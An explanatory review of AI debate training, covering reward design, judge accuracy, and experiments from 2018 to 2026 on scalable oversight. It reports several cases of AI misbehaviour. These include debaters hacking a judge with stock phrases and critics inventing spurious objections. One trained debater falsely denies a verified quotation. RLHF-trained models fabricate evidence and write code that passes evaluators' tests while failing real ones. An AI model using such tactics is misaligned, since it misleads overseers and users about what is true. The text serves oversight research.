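# Training language models to debate with reinforcement learning: reward design, honesty and judge exploitation

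## The debate game and why honesty was expected to win (2018)

In debate training, two language models, usually copies of the same one, argue over the answer to a question before a judge, and the judge's verdict sets the reward from which both learn. The judge may be a person or another model and is usually less capable than the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to supervise AI systems on work that no person could check unaided.

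Ordinary training has trouble with such work because it rewards approval. A human or machine rater scores what the model produces, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more common. Raters who can tell good work from bad will reward accurate answers, but otherwise the model learns to produce whatever the rater likes. Reward hacking means collecting reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring. In judge hacking, those flaws are a judge's errors, and the score rises while the answers and arguments get no better. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a listener at the expense of accuracy. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), for example, models that knew the judge's character tended to defend the position that suited the judge over the one they had favored beforehand.

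### How the game works

Irving and colleagues' remedy was to add a second model, as able as the first, with a reason to look for flaws. Both debaters receive a question and state their answers, which may agree. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, after which the judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. Copies of one model play both sides. This technique, called self-play, was also behind the strongest Go and chess programs of the time. It keeps the opponents evenly matched, so each gets harder to beat as the other improves. After training, developers can skip the debate and use only the opening answer.

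The running example is a question about where to go on vacation. The first debater proposes Alaska. The second proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would pick it. The first replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time. The second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. This goes on until one debater has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The exchange follows a single line of argument and never covers everything relevant to the choice. A debater that abandons its line halfway, for example by proposing Hawaii, loses.

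Many later experiments use an asymmetric version in which one debater, the proposer, gives and defends an answer and the other, the critic, assesses or attacks it. The judge then only has to decide whether to accept the answer.

In the research literature, "debate" can also mean a group discussion in which several models work on a question together, as in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). Typically each model answers, reads the others' answers and revises its own, and a majority vote decides the final answer. No judge picks a winner, and the models' weights do not change. In *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), five copies of a small model averaged 76.9% across seven benchmarks when they voted on their first answers, and at best 73.8% after discussion; a single copy averaged 72.1%. Such groups can also fail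 through sycophancy among peers, which *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) describes as agents converging on a wrong consensus under social pressure. These results are weak evidence about debate before a judge, where a debater that gives in to its opponent loses its reward.

### Why a lie should lose

The whole 2018 proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical question and gave reasons to expect it to be true.

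One reason to expect honesty to win came from a game that people played on a website OpenAI built. Two debaters see a photograph that the judge cannot see. The honest debater says it shows a cat, and the liar says it shows a dog. The honest debater marks a small rectangle and says that its center is the cat's green eye. The liar says the green is a blade of grass, but grass would also leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. The liar has to keep inventing explanations until the two disagree about a single pixel, which the honest debater can reveal and nobody can fake. According to OpenAI's announcement of its paper *AI safety via debate* (2018), the honest player tended to win these informal games. The staff usually had to limit how fast the judge could ask for information, to give the liar time to invent explanations.

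The rules also help the honest debater. A debater can win by exposing a flaw in one of its opponent's arguments, even if the others stand. Neither debater is assigned a false answer, so one that knows the truth is free to defend it. Irving and colleagues therefore hoped that play would settle into Nash equilibria (pairs of strategies in which neither side gains by changing only its own) where both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also bet that ordinary gradient-based training could find such an equilibrium, and that the resulting models would be about as capable as models trained with no safety measures. The evidence for the first bet was the record of self-play in board games and video games.

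The theoretical support came from an analogy with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory that solving them takes. Replace the judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, the usual stand-in for "feasible." Alone, this judge can decide the problems in the class P. If one model hands it a solution to check, its reach extends to NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to verify. Add an opponent, and the question becomes whether some move x exists such that the judge H still accepts after every possible reply y:

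∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

That is one level harder again, and each further turn adds a level. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play lets the same limited judge decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes, which a small case can illustrate. Suppose the question is how many primes are below 16. The answer is 6, but a dishonest proposer says 7. The proposer must then split the range in half and give a count for each half. The two counts must add up to 7, so at least one is false. Say it claims 4 primes below 8, which is true, and 3 from 8 to 15, where there are really 2. The critic points to the false count, and the proposer splits that range again, claiming 1 prime from 8 to 11 and 2 from 12 to 15. The critic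 points to the second count, and the proposer claims 1 prime in 12 and 13, and 1 in 14 and 15. The critic points to the second again, and the proposer claims that 14 is not prime but 15 is. The judge checks only 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and the proposer loses. Four rounds of halving cover 16 numbers. Two hundred rounds would cover every number below 2²⁰⁰, a range too large for any known method to count the primes in, and the judge would still only have to add the counts and check one number at the end.

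Irving and colleagues were clear that this is only an analogy. The proof grants the debaters unlimited computing power and a judge that never errs. It also needs a critic that can tell which half is false, but a dishonest proposer may be able to build an obfuscated argument, whose flaw no debater can find. Later theorists have worked on the guarantee. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a protocol as successful if every equilibrium leads to correct answers on almost all questions. Against false claims, it guarantees that every dishonest strategy has some winning reply, though the right reply may depend on the strategy in complicated ways. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy, so honest play wins whatever the opponent does. That should make training easier, since a model can learn one good policy instead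 of a separate answer to each trick.

### A test with handwritten digits

In 2018 no language model could hold a usable debate, so Irving and colleagues tried the game on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They first trained a small neural network, the judge, to name a digit from four or six random bright pixels. Two players then saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing bright pixels until the judge had four or six. In the main version, both players had to name their digits in advance, and the judge chose whichever of the two it rated more likely. In a harder version, the liar could change its digit during the game and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit.

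| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest player wins, liar may change its story | Honest player wins, digits named in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The judge did much better with pixels chosen half by an honest player and half by a liar than with random pixels. OpenAI attributed this to images being more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly show a lie. Much of the gain depended on making the liar commit to a specific false answer. The order of play also mattered. With six pixels and no commitment, the honest player won 81.5% of games when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first.

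The experiment favored honesty in one important way, because the players could choose misleading pixels but could not forge them. Debaters who argue in sentences can make things up. The players were also not trained; a search program picked each pixel after simulating 10,000 continuations, with full access to the judge. The result is decent evidence that honesty has an advantage when play is near-perfect and the evidence is trustworthy, but it left open whether a model would learn to play that way.

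### From a verdict to a training signal

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a judge's verdicts as rewards to train models. A proposer solved a mathematics problem and a critic responded to the solution. The judge, a weaker model, read the question, the solution and the critique, then voted on whether the final answer was correct. It voted eight separate times because a model's output varies between samples. If six of the eight votes accept the answer, the proposer's reward is r = 6/8 = 0.75 and the critic's is 1 − r = 0.25. The two rewards always sum to 1, so the game is constant-sum. Subtracting one half from each makes it zero-sum, with rewards of +0.25 and −0.25, and leaves the incentives unchanged.

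A policy-gradient method then adjusts the model's weights so that the words of a well-rewarded response become more probable and those of a badly rewarded one less so. "Well" needs a yardstick, and a common one is the average over a group of attempts at the same prompt. The difference is the advantage:

advantage = r − (mean reward of the group)

If the proposer's attempts at this problem average 0.5, the 0.75 counts as +0.25 and training reinforces that solution. If they average 0.9, it counts as −0.15 and training discourages the solution. This comparison comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization, which DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeekMath model and later used at larger scale for DeepSeek-R1. *OR Else* (2026) explains that the standard version also divides by the group's standard deviation.

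With two players, researchers must choose which rewards to compare. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, ran eight debates on each question and averaged the proposers' rewards and the critics' rewards separately. If the critic's reward is 1 − r, its advantage is then the proposer's with the sign reversed. Kenton and colleagues instead held a debate fixed up to a randomly chosen turn, sampled several versions of that turn, continued each one to a verdict, and updated the model on that turn alone. This compares a critique with other critiques of the same solution, which is a fairer test.

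In both experiments the judge was frozen, so training never altered it. Developers can also train the judge before they train the debaters. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo on human verdicts, then used its confidence in a debater's side as that debater's reward. They had found the untrained version sycophantic, since it agreed with a lone advocate 72% of the time even though the advocate was right only half the time. Irving and colleagues warned against training the judge jointly with the debaters. Training a judge on correct answers during the game requires knowledge that debate is supposed to do without.

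Because the reward here is a model's verdict, the method is a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead replaces the judge with an automatic check against the known correct answer, the ground truth. Kenton and colleagues had the correct answers but used them only to measure results, not to train the debaters. Truth therefore doesn't enter the reward calculation above. If six votes accept a wrong solution, the proposer still gets 0.75 and the model moves toward solutions of that kind. A critic that turns two more votes earns another 0.25, whether the error it points out is real or invented. Any honesty has to come from opponents whose play makes lying earn less reward.

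### When play leads away from the truth

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) worked out cases in which truth-telling isn't favored. They call a debate truth-promoting if optimal play always ends in the right answer, and they point out that a debate selects the most persuasive answer. In their toy version, each statement must truthfully reveal one fact, and the judge updates its beliefs correctly on that fact but stops listening after a set number of statements. Such a debate finds the truth whenever the answer depends on no more facts than one debater has time to reveal.

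Beyond that point, debate can fail badly. Suppose the question is whether thirty switches are all on, and they are. Each debater gets ten statements. The honest one shows ten switches that are on, while the other talks about something else. The judge gives each of the remaining twenty an even chance of being on, and so puts the probability of the true answer at about one in a million. Other questions let a debater stall by raising a problem that looks fatal and takes the honest side a whole turn to explain away. On others, the judge swings to whoever spoke last. Kovařík and Carey suggest swapping the speaking order and distrusting the debate if the debaters' rewards change much.

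Their judge is naive, since it ignores the fact that an interested party chose the evidence. A shrewder judge does not necessarily do better. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) proves that zero-sum debate can settle into babbling, in which the messages carry no information and the judge does no better than if it ignored them. The proof assumes that debaters face no penalty for making a statement, whether true or false. The result does not apply to the prime-counting game or the digit game, because the judge can check a number for itself in the first and a pixel in the second. Being able to check something is probably the most important condition on the 2018 claim, and a debate in prose meets it only if the judge can verify the step that finally decides the argument.

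Irving and colleagues worried that a judge might simply keep believing what it already believed. They also worried that training might go in circles, with both debaters learning honesty and forgetting how to catch lies because they no longer meet any, until one goes back to lying and wins for a while. One heading in their paper reads "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" They considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but decided against it because, without an independent definition of honesty, the two could collude on statements that sound consistent but are false. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, similarly argue that even in theory the signal is accurate only if both models try as hard as they can to win.

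### Correct answers, correct verdicts, honest arguments

Success in debate training can mean three things. Proposer accuracy is the share of the proposer's answers that are correct. Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that agree with the ground truth. Honesty is whether the debaters argue what is true and relevant or say whatever will win the debate. The hope in 2018 was that all three would rise together, but nothing in the reward links them.

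Suppose a critic attacks every answer so effectively that the judge accepts only 30% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If half the answers are correct, the average reward is 0.2. Correct answers earn more than this on average and wrong ones earn less, so training still pushes the proposer toward correct answers. Judge accuracy is 60%. If the proposer improves until 90% of its answers are correct, judge accuracy falls to 36%, even though the judge still accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rates. Wells and colleagues saw something similar, except that their judge also got worse at accepting correct answers. Proposer accuracy kept rising while the critic's spurious critiques, objections with no real substance, led the judge to reject more and more correct answers.

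The other combinations are possible too. A judge that catches every error has perfect accuracy even if the proposer is never right. A critic can win a correct verdict dishonestly by inventing a flaw in a solution that is wrong for another reason. In the game with the switches, the judge reaches a false conclusion from true statements alone.

Researchers disagree about how much the third outcome matters. Irving and colleagues hoped for equilibria in which both sides tell the truth. Brown-Cohen and Kenton care about the proposer's first answer, the only part they would keep after training. They accept a lying critic, much as a court accepts an attorney who argues a case regardless of its merits. The comparison is flawed because, in their experiment, one set of weights plays both parts, so the model that learned to bluff as the critic also answers the user.

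In one of the first attempts to train language models for debate, Arnesen and colleagues avoided part of this problem by assigning each debater an answer to defend, one correct and one incorrect. This abandons the 2018 rule that nobody has to lie. It also makes proposer accuracy meaningless, so they had to rely on judge accuracy to measure whether training had led toward the truth.

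## Training models to defend assigned answers (2023–2024)

Most early experiments with assigned answers, including the one by Arnesen and colleagues, used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science fiction stories of around five thousand words. Researchers keep two answers to each question, the correct one and the wrong one that readers found most tempting, and assign one to each debater. The debaters read the text, but the judge sees only the question, the two answers and what the debaters write, including the passages they quote. A program compares each quotation with the text and marks it as verified or unverified.

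Hiding the story puts the judge at a disadvantage even if the same model plays every part. Like the pixels in the digit game, verified quotations can be genuine and still mislead. In one debate published in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023), the question was where a character called Dan took another called Blote, who wanted a time machine. One debater argued for a time machine factory and the other for a prison, which was correct because Dan had brought Blote to a place where people "do time." The debater for the factory quoted Blote on his arrival, admiring what he took for an assembly area, and the program verified the quotation. The debater for the prison quoted the lines in which their machine passes through a barred door, but the program marked that passage as unverified, probably because of a copying error. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations.

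### Debaters without debate training

The first trials used human debaters and found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers, with a bonus whenever a judge picked their side. The judges had 90 seconds to look at the story. They did better when they also saw excerpts the writers had chosen, but the arguments didn't help. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added rebuttals, which didn't help either. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with excerpts alone and 72.2% of the time when they also saw arguments and counter-arguments, but the difference was not significant.

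Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result after changing several things at once. They hid the story from the judge completely, let the judge ask questions, and let each debate run until the judge chose to stop. Most of their debaters came from New York University's debate team. They assigned the answers so that one side always defended the right answer and the other a wrong one, which makes it easy to measure how often the judge picks the right one.

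Michael and colleagues also introduced consultancy, which later studies adopted as a comparison for debate. A single consultant, with no opponent, argues to the judge for one answer, which is wrong half the time. They meant it to represent the worst case of ordinary training on human approval, in which the rater can't tell a true answer from a false one. Dishonest human consultants fooled their judges 40% of the time. In about half of the mistaken verdicts on consultancies, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal key evidence of the kind an opponent would have supplied.

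Debate lost its advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. The model quoted less of the story, repeated quotations it had already used, and was bad at deceiving judges. Judges were right 87% of the time when it was consulting for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it was consulting for the right one.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, made model debaters more persuasive without training them. Their main method was best-of-N sampling, in which the debater writes up to N versions of an argument and another model picks the one most likely to persuade a judge. Without any arguments to read, model judges were right 48% of the time and human judges 60%. Debate helped both groups much more than consultancy did. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar gap on a topic about which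 people already have opinions. Human judges of claims about COVID-19 became more accurate after debates (from 63.2% to 70.1%) and slightly less accurate after consultancies (from 61.4% to 60.0%).

| Study | Debaters | Judges | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% |
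| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo, best of 16 | Models | 76% | 54% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo, best of 16 | People | 88% | 78% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Models | People | 70.1% | 60.0% |

Much of the widest gap in the table comes from how easily the judge was persuaded. Arnesen and colleagues report that the model judge in that experiment agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. If half the consultants are defending wrong answers, a judge that always agrees is right half the time, so an accuracy of 54% is about what one would expect. The gap was 10 points with human judges, who were harder to fool.

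More importantly, Khan and colleagues found that the judge became more accurate as they selected more persuasive debaters, because selection helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer. With consultants, the judge became less accurate as persuasiveness increased. If the debate result held under training, developers could make verdicts more accurate by rewarding debaters for persuading a judge, without supplying correct answers. But Khan and colleagues limited the claim to debates with verifiable evidence, pointing out that without the quotation check, a debater could make up a story in which its answer was true.

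The trend was much weaker in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), which tested a broader set of nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions where nothing was hidden from the judge. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. Against the more demanding baseline of a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only when the judge couldn't see the text. On the other tasks, judges weaker than the debaters gained little or nothing. Even on the reading tasks, judges did better with the article than with a debate about it. Choosing the best of four arguments made debaters more persuasive but didn't significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Kenton and colleagues called this a mildly bad sign for debate training, since best-of-N selection is an easy way to approximate it.

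### Anthropic's reinforcement learning run

By then Anthropic had already used reinforcement learning to train versions of Claude 2 to argue for assigned answers, as Radhakrishnan reported in the 2023 update. Earlier attempts at the company had failed because the models didn't engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds. The new debates therefore had only one round. Each debater wrote its argument without seeing the other's, so it had to anticipate objections.

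The reward came from the judge's logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next words before turning them into probabilities. If ℓ(A) and ℓ(B) are the logits for the two answers, then:

reward for debater A = ℓ(A) − ℓ(B)

reward for debater B = ℓ(B) − ℓ(A)

With two options, this difference equals the natural logarithm of the odds. If the judge assigns 80% probability to answer A, debater A receives a reward of 1.39 and debater B receives −1.39. At 99%, the rewards are 4.60 and −4.60. The reward has no upper limit, so a debater that is already winning can still gain a lot by moving the judge's probability closer to 100%.

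Each argument also earned a bonus from a preference model, a separate model that rates the quality of text. The two debaters' rewards therefore no longer summed to zero, since both could score higher by writing better. Further runs showed that the bonus was unnecessary, because training on the judge's verdict alone produced similar results.

In the first experiments, the researchers trained only the debater, which soon learned to hack the judge by using phrases it favored. When arguing for a wrong answer, the debater began by conceding that the other choice might look correct at first glance, then said that a closer look favored its own, a claim that needed no support from the story. The problem went away when the researchers trained the judge at the same time to predict the correct answer from the question and the two arguments.

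That remedy reintroduces ground truth through the judge, which Irving and colleagues had warned against. Radhakrishnan proposed limiting this dependence by training the judge on tasks with known answers, then freezing it while the debaters learned a new task. The 2023 run did not try a new task; it used 1,586 questions for training and 500 others from the same dataset for testing.

On the test questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 74.7% after 25 training steps and 77.7% after 50. A second judge, trained the same way but without debates, began at 67.2% and ended at 67.0%. It probably did better than chance because the wording of the answers hinted at which was correct, or because the model had encountered some of the texts before. Since the second judge did not improve with training, the first must have learned to make better use of the arguments rather than merely to guess better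 from the questions.

The increase reflects differences in the judge, since each of the three figures averages over debaters of every strength, early and late in training. Radhakrishnan also held the judge fixed and compared debaters by their Elo ratings, the measure of playing strength used in chess. Training had clearly made the debaters more convincing, but debates between two strong ones did not clearly lead to better verdicts than debates between two weak ones. When the two differed in strength, the judge's accuracy depended heavily on which side the stronger one argued. A fully trained judge resisted this better, though far from completely. Radhakrishnan thought that the models of the time were probably too weak to show the hoped-for benefit of training debaters.

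### Branching debates and a graded reward

Arnesen and colleagues, at New York University, kept the judge frozen while they trained the debaters, so any improvement in its verdicts had to come from the debates. For the debaters, they used an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's open model Llama 3 and first taught it to imitate speeches from Michael and colleagues' human debaters and Khan and colleagues' GPT-4 debaters. In each debate, both sides gave an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech in reply.

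The judge's confidence served as the reward, so it had to be calibrated, meaning that the judge should be right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The original GPT-4 Turbo was overconfident. An overconfident judge gives a poor reward signal because a good speech and a slightly better one both score close to 1. Arnesen and colleagues trained the judge on human verdicts, about a tenth of which may have been wrong. They then got the best calibration by using the probability the judge assigned to each debater's name rather than the percentage it wrote down.

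The model had to try alternatives to learn which speeches worked, so one debater in each practice debate gave two versions of every speech. Its two openings started two separate debates, and each of those split again at the second speech, giving the judge four endings to score. Suppose the judge's confidence in this debater is 0.8 and 0.6 at the two endings that follow the first opening, and 0.5 and 0.3 at the two that follow the second. Each opening gets the average of its endings, 0.7 for the first and 0.4 for the second, while the four closing speeches keep their own scores. This gives three comparisons, one between the openings and one between the closing speeches in each branch.

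The model learned from these comparisons through a version of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Ordinary DPO takes pairs of responses and only needs to know which is better. Arnesen and colleagues also wanted to use how much better it was. They turned the rewards r₁ and r₂ of two speeches into a target, the probability that the first should be preferred:

target = σ(γ(r₁ − r₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and γ sets how steeply the target changes with the difference. They used γ = 7 for debate. The openings in the example differ by 0.3, which gives a target of 0.89. The closing speeches in each branch differ by 0.2, which gives 0.80. Ordinary DPO would treat all of these preferences as certain.

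The model's own preference comes from how far training has shifted its probabilities. For a speech y written in response to a prompt x:

shift(y) = log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

preference = σ(β(shift(y₁) − shift(y₂)))

π is the probability under the model in training, and π₀ the probability under the model as it was before DPO. At the start the two are equal, both shifts are zero and the preference is 0.5. The constant β, set to 0.5, controls how strongly the method holds the model near its starting point. Training then minimizes:

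loss = −target × log(preference) − (1 − target) × log(1 − preference) + α × L

The first two terms are the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the preference equals the target. If the target is 0.80 and the preference climbs past it, the loss pushes it back down, so a slight advantage in the judge's eyes has only a limited effect on the model. L is a supervised loss that encourages the model to make the better speech more likely, with a small weight of α = 0.005. (The paper's formula has the speech's probability in place of L, which would have the opposite effect if one minimized it literally.)

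Arnesen and colleagues compared several ways of turning the judge's confidence into reward, including the logit, the log-odds measure Anthropic had used, and the logarithm of the judge's probability, which Michael and colleagues had used to score their human debaters. Under plain confidence, moving the judge from 50% to 59% earns the same reward as moving the judge from 90% to 99%, but under the logit the second move earns more than six times as much. Models trained on the logit or the logarithm beat those trained with ordinary DPO. The model trained on plain confidence narrowly beat both, winning 58% of its debates against one and 59% against the other.

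Arnesen and colleagues used preference optimization rather than online reinforcement learning. They generated debates in two large rounds, with 7,512 comparisons in each, and trained the final model on the stored results. In Anthropic's run, the debater kept producing new arguments with its latest weights and learned from each batch. Training on stored debates is easier to tune, but it gives the model fewer chances to find a weakness in the judge and build on it, so the results are weak evidence about what would happen in a long online run.

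### What made the verdicts better

After training, the final model won 67% of its debates against other versions, compared with 31% for the imitation-trained model. Over the same training, judge accuracy on 433 test questions rose by 4 percentage points, an effect that Anthropic's run had not shown. The probability of seeing this rise by chance was less than one in a million. The judge had never trained on these debaters' speeches, and the debaters had not been rewarded for accurate verdicts. Accuracy improved on both easier and harder questions.

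Consultants trained in the same way also became more persuasive. The judge sided with them 36% of the time at first and about half the time at the end, but its verdicts got no more accurate. To find out why debate did better, Arnesen and colleagues had the judge read the consultants' speeches in three different ways:

| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy, averaged over training |
|---|---|
| Single consultancy: one consultant, right half the time | 68% |
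| Ensembled consultancy: a consultant for each answer, judged separately, with the two scores averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy: a consultant for each answer, judged side by side | 75% |
| Debate: two debaters who can reply to each other | 77% |

Of debate's 9-point lead over single consultancy, 4 points therefore come from the judge hearing a case for each answer and 3 from being able to compare the cases directly, neither of which requires debating. The remaining 2 points come from everything else that sets debate apart, including the replies and the different training.

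A further experiment helps separate those two. Arnesen and colleagues trained models for single-round debates, in which neither side can reply. The judge was just as accurate as with two rounds. A one-round debate also looks exactly like double consultancy to the judge, so any difference between them must come from training. In the second half of training, the judge was more accurate with the debate-trained models than with the consultants, although the lead over the final consultant was not statistically significant.

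The opponent seems to have mattered mainly during training. An unsupported claim probably earns less reward when the judge also sees a better-supported speech, so the model learns to stop making such claims. Refutation seems to have added little, which fits poorly with the 2018 argument. Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues also found that extra rounds didn't help, and Anthropic's debaters never saw each other's arguments. The best evidence that replies can matter comes from Michael and colleagues' human debates. In a quarter of the mistaken verdicts, the judge had stopped after the first round, before either side could answer the other. Refutation may have added little in the trained debates simply because an eight-billion-parameter model was bad at it.

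The speeches changed in ways that fit this explanation. Over training, debaters came to quote 96% more words from the story. Consultants came to quote 70% fewer, though this figure varied widely and was barely statistically significant, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches repeated their first. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had not been trained to judge debates. Debaters' win rates under the two judges correlated at 0.98, so whatever made a debater more convincing to one judge worked almost equally well on the other. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the quirks of the judge they trained against. However, both judges were OpenAI models and may share weaknesses that this test would miss.

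A model can learn to use more evidence without learning to be truthful about it, as one example from Arnesen and colleagues shows. They printed debates on two randomly chosen questions, one of which asks whether a man wanted to propose to his girlfriend that they live together for a while or that they marry forever. One trained debater supports marriage with a verified line in which the man plans to say he will need a wife "for at least a year or two." Its opponent, whose side the story seems to favor, replies that the line is not in the story, then quotes the identical sentence and calls it a different one. The debater for marriage uses much of its quotation allowance on a passage about the man kicking an elevator door. A judge could catch the opponent's false denial by checking the verification marks.

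### The cost of assigning sides

Assigning answers built dishonesty into the training. In each of Arnesen and colleagues' two rounds, half of the 7,512 comparisons came from a debater defending the wrong answer, and in those the preferred speech was the one that did more to mislead the judge. Both halves trained the same weights. If such training improves verdicts, it does so by helping the honest side more than the dishonest one, and a developer would still end up with a model trained to argue for both right and wrong answers.

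The honest side may also have had an easier task than it would against a capable liar. Khan and colleagues noted that their debaters had already had training that encourages honesty, which could weaken the one assigned the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues raised the same concern about future training. If the dishonest debaters are artificially weak, the honest ones never learn to counter the strongest lies, which may appear later in a more capable model.

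In a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael said that debate had so far made the supervisor more accurate, while the goal was to train models that are more accurate themselves. Neither training run could test whether debate does this, because the models were assigned their answers. Researchers let the proposer choose what to defend only in later work.

Assigning sides also makes debate look better in comparison with consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the evidence for debate's advantage comes from experiments in which the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time. A real assistant usually tries to answer correctly. Kenton and colleagues (2024) worked out which answer their model would have chosen itself. On the questions with no hidden text or images, that answer was correct 84% of the time, so a judge could have scored 84%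 by always accepting it.

Kenton and colleagues then looked only at the consultancies in which the model had argued for the answer it would have chosen. Judges were about as easily convinced when that answer was wrong as when it was right. When the model faced an opponent, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones. A model trained on such verdicts without an opponent would receive about as much reward for a wrong answer as for a right one.

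## What models learn when they persuade a judge unopposed (2024–2026)

If wrong answers get almost as much reward as right ones, training without an opponent should make a model more convincing but no more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train on approval. The reward usually comes from a reward model, a separate model trained to predict human ratings.

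### Misleading human evaluators

Wen and colleagues trained small models on two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a QuALITY question and argued for its choice. Its reward came from one of two reward models: one imitated people's ratings of arguments about such questions, and the other imitated votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In the second, a model wrote programs and earned reward by passing the two easiest tests for each problem, since a pilot study had shown that people check code with a few simple tests.

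People then evaluated the models' work from before and after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, with the story in front of them. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The models' accuracy barely changed, but the share of wrong answers that readers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second. The share of wrong programs that students accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

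The trained models fabricated more believable evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their programs became harder to read but better at passing the evaluators' own tests. One faulty program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the untrained model's attempt passed 58.3%. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on a reward for correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so the problem seems to come from flaws in the original reward.

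Those flaws were more serious than the paper had disclosed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut each story to a few hundred words during training. For about 87% of the questions, the remaining text did not contain enough information to determine the answer, so the model could not learn to answer them correctly. The reward models did not see the story at all, so the reward could not measure whether an answer was correct.

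Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, giving both models the full story. They also used a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, yet the reward hacking did not return. The original result therefore depended on more than the cut stories. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, whose prompts were also cut short about a third of the time.

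Wen and colleagues said the limits were deliberate, because real raters often lack the time to check long texts. The judge in consultancy on QuALITY is in a similar position, but the consultant has read the whole story. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the model saw only a fragment and usually could not know the answer, so it could learn almost nothing except persuasion. The experiment is good evidence that people are misled by what a model learns when its reward does not depend on the truth, but weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. It also provides little evidence about how well an opponent would do. An opponent that had read the whole story could expose an invented quotation, but one trained on the same fragment often could not.

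### A better judge and a better exploit

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale, tested whether a more careful judge could solve the problem. It used general requests, such as essays and advice, that have no single correct answer. In place of ground truth, the researchers used scores from 0 to 9 given by a large model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and trained smaller models to imitate them. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others, also trained on the large model's reasoning, reasoned at length first.

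Liu and colleagues then used the small judges to train three other models. The reward was the judge's expected score, the average of the possible scores weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. If a judge gave a score of 8 a 60% probability and a score of 5 a 40% probability, the reward would be 6.8.

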